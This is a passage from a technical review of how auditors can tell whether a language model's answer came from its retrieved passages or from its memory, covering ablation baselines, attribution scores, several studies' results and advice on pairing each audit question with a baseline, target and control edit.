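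Even the best scores can't reliably label individual claims, because parametric claims (those that come from the model's memory) are rare. No matter how few claims the researchers flagged as parametric, at most 45% of the flags were correct on any model. If missing a parametric claim is $c$ times as harmful as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds $1/(1+c)$. When the two errors are equally harmful, that threshold is 50%, which no model reached. When $c = 3$, it is 25%, and flagging reduced the total harm on three of the six models.

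The reason the entailment check failed is less certain. Abbas and colleagues argue that it can't work because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain the test result, because the edit had removed the original value from every passage. None of the passages cited for Qwen2.5-7B's 35 parametric claims contained the value claimed, yet the checker gave those claims a higher average entailment score than the contextual ones (0.329 against 0.214). It apparently didn't detect the changed numbers. A better checker might detect them and still fail in ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree.

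### What the labels reward

The comparison is partly circular, because the labels also come from replacing a value. It shows which score best predicts how a model responds to an edited passage, but a different score may better identify where the original answer came from.

Suppose a model copies two dates from its passages. The first date was absent from its training data, but it learned the second well in training. When the analyst changes both dates in the passages, the model outputs the new first date but keeps the original second one, so the protocol labels the first claim contextual and the second parametric. The entropy score matches these labels, because removing the context makes the model uncertain about the first date only. A score that correctly traced both dates to the passages would be counted as wrong on the second.

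The labels also change with the size of the edit, as described earlier, although the origin of the original answers can't have changed.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their best score measures what the model knew, not what it used. The value's log-probability with no context had an average AUROC of about 0.74, even though a score computed without the passages can't show whether the model used them. Scores computed only with the context present were no better than chance on five of the six models. Once a passage supplies the date, the model is confident whether or not it already knew the date.

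Splitting Qwen2.5-7B's claims by what the model knew shows where the score fails:

| Could the model produce the value without passages? | Claims | Parametric | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 13.2% | 0.651 |
| No | 205 | 2.9% | 0.812 |

The second AUROC is unreliable because it rests on only six parametric claims. The first matters more to an auditor. If a model couldn't have produced a value from memory, the value probably came from the context. The origin is harder to determine when either memory or the context could have supplied the value, and in those cases the score is only modestly better than guessing.

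### Known origins without a conflict

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that labels based on conflicting facts confuse an answer's origin with the way the model resolves the conflict. They built a dataset in which only one origin is possible:

1. GPT-4o mini picks out names from a Wikipedia passage.
2. Three different prompts test whether the model under study can supply a name without the passage. If any of them succeeds, the name counts as known.
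3. If the name is known, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it, so the model has to recall it. If it is unknown, the name stays in the passage for the model to read.
4. The model completes a sentence that calls for the name, and the researchers record its internal state.

Small classifiers trained on these internal states distinguished recalled names from read ones with an F1 of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in the text explain only part of the result. The higher score qualifies the finding that nothing measured with the context present is informative, because Abbas and colleagues tested only the model's output probabilities, and its internal states may contain more information.

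These labels are more reliable, but they exclude the difficult cases, because the answer is never available from both the passage and the model's memory. The name also appears in the prompt in every contextual case and in no parametric one. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting whether the model is copying a name from the prompt, which may not help when the model could either copy the name or recall it.

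The dataset would still be a useful minimum test for reliance scores. Deleting the passage should greatly lower the answer's probability when the model had to read the name, but lower it much less when the model had to recall it. A score that fails this test isn't suitable for an audit, although one that passes could still fail when the model could either read or recall the name.

Trinh and colleagues controlled what the model knew by fine-tuning it on three of the six segments in each context. To test whether attribution scores could identify those segments, they kept only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original, could answer without context. To convert the scores into labels, they counted a segment as contextual for AttriBoT and TokenShapley if it received more than an equal share of the total score; for ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared each segment's score with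 how much of the response the model could recover without context.

All four methods were right about half the time on all three models, about the same as guessing. The best accuracy was 0.52. Other thresholds would not have helped, because AUROC was also close to 0.5 on the two models where it was reported.

This result is weaker evidence about reliance than it seems. The fine-tuned model could already answer every question in the test, so removing any one segment should have had little effect, whether or not that segment was in the training data. The labels also record only what the model had seen before, and a model can still read and use a passage it was trained on. The test therefore shows that auditors can't use a low reliance score to identify text the model has already learned.

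Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, look for a trace of earlier training inside the model. They ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia passage in the context and compared the internal states at the last token. If $h_\ell^{c}$ and $h_\ell^{0}$ are the states at layer $\ell$ with and without the passage, their measure is

$$\langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\, v_\ell \rangle,$$

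which is how far the passage moves the state along a chosen direction $v_\ell$. A classifier then used these shifts from several layers to predict whether the passage had been in the training data.

AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for older methods based on the probability of the passage's text. Those methods used less information because they didn't compare the model's behaviour with and without the passage. The classifier also scored 0.84 to 0.97 on books across three models, but it was no better than chance on a third dataset, MIMIR.

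The labels are doubtful, however. Yu and colleagues treated passages from before March 2017 as seen and those from after February 2018 as unseen, but the models date from 2024 and were probably trained on newer Wikipedia text too. The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish old passages from new ones. Passages matched by topic gave similar results, but matching by topic doesn't remove differences in date. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure on MIMIR to its two groups coming from different collections of text, which is puzzling because such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

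The method can't show for certain which source a model used for any single answer. A model that saw a passage in training can answer from memory, but it may still read the passage.

None of these designs covers the case an auditor most needs, where either the passage or the model's memory could have supplied an ordinary answer and there is a reliable record of which one did.

### Matching the question to the choices

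An auditor can still ask what would have happened under a specific change. The table lists a suitable baseline, target and comparison for each of five such questions.

| Question | Ablation baseline | Target quantity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this passage needed? | Deletion, alone and with any copies of the fact | Log-probability of the claim's key tokens | Deleting random text of the same length |
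| Would the model have repeated another value? | A false value in every copy | The value in the new answer | A paraphrase that changes as many tokens |
| Did the wording matter? | Several paraphrases | Log-probability of the original answer and the meaning of the new one | Paraphrases of an unrelated passage |
| Would the user have read a different answer? | The passage the search would have returned instead | Meaning of new answers | New answers from the unchanged context |
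| Could the model have answered from memory? | Deletion of the whole context | Log-probability or entropy at the disputed value | The same deletion for an invented fact |

**Was this passage needed?** The auditor should delete everything the real decision would remove. For example, if a company is considering withdrawing a manual and the search returned three passages from it, the auditor should delete all three together.

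If the question is whether the model would still have answered correctly, the target should be correctness rather than the original answer's probability. The choice of target can change which attribution method looks best. When Trinh and colleagues measured how the highest-ranked segments affected correct answers, TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings. It led in only one of 27 comparisons on three other datasets, where the target was log-probability. Because the datasets differ, the target may not explain the whole reversal.

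**Would the model have repeated another value?** Replacing the value in the passage with a false one answers this question directly. The circularity described above is not a problem here, because the auditor wants to know how the model responds to a changed passage. The false value should resemble the error that worries the auditor. For example, a small change can represent an outdated price, and a tenfold change can represent a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose.

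**Did the wording matter?** The choice of target depends on what "matter" means. A publisher who suspects that an answer copied its phrasing needs the probability of the original words. An auditor who suspects that an alarming tone changed a model's medical advice needs to know whether the new advice differs in meaning.

**Would the user have read a different answer?** The altered prompt should be the one the system would have produced without the source. If the next search result states the same fact as the removed source, the auditor should still include it, because the system would have based the user's answer on it. The instructions and sampling settings should also match the deployed system.

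**Could the model have answered from memory?** The prompt must allow the model to use its own knowledge, or it may refuse to answer even when it knows the fact. An invented fact is a useful comparison, because it shows how far the answer's probability falls when the passages are removed and the model can't have memorized the answer. If the drop for the real fact is small, the model could have answered without the passages, though it may still have used them.

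These tests can give different results without contradicting one another. Suppose a model is given one relevant passage, which dates a treaty to 1648, and it answers "1648". Deleting the passage lowers the log-probability of "1648" by only 0.02 nats, but changing the date in the passage to 1651 makes the model answer "1651". The model didn't need the passage to give its original answer, but it would have followed the passage if the date had been wrong. Neither result shows whether the model originally took the date from the passage or recalled it from memory.

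### Four pieces of advice and where they conflict

The first piece of advice is to name the question before choosing a method. This follows from Yang and colleagues' point about wording, that an effect has no definite size if different ways of making the change lead to different results. One remedy is to specify the change more precisely. For example, "How much did the answer rely on passage 3?" could become "Would the answer have been different if the search had returned its sixth result instead of passage 3?", which specifies what takes the passage's place.

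Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting more than one baseline, treating agreement between them as strong evidence and any gap as a measure of uncertainty. As a check, they examined four cases where an explanation had highlighted words like "a" instead of "gorgeous", and both of their baselines gave the explanation a win rate of zero. But four obvious failures provide little evidence about closer cases.

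This advice conflicts with the first if each baseline suits a different question. In the treaty example, the gap between the deletion and false-value scores doesn't indicate uncertainty, and averaging them would hide both findings. It is better to compare baselines that represent the same change, which for a missing passage could be deletion, blocked attention and neutral filler. Basu and Chakraborty also suggest treating two conflicting results as bounds, but this is too strong because both could be too high or both too low.

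Monteiro Paes and colleagues make the third recommendation, to use log-probability by default. They average it over the whole answer, so an auditor checking a single fact should score only the disputed token. Log-probability also can't show what a user would have read without a given passage. To find out, an auditor can rank ten passages by log-probability with eleven fixed-answer runs, then have the model answer again without each of the top few. This could miss a low-scoring passage whose removal changes the answer because two options were nearly tied.

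The fourth is to compare every effect with a control edit. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of racial bias in pain treatment and found five significant effects of changing the patient's demographics. In four of the five cases, a harmless edit also had a significant effect. They also tested a simpler control, which adds the same irrelevant sentence to the start of every prompt. This control is a poor match for deletion because it makes the prompt longer.

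A control edit is compatible with all the other advice, but the analyst still needs a clear question, because the control doesn't show whether the analyst made the right change. The control also has to suit the baseline. For example, a paraphrase is a reasonable control when the baseline is a false value, but a paraphrase baseline needs a different control.

The advice therefore works best when the auditor writes down the question, then chooses the baseline and target that fit it, and then selects the control, all before running anything. A second baseline for the same question is worth the extra runs when the result will affect a decision.
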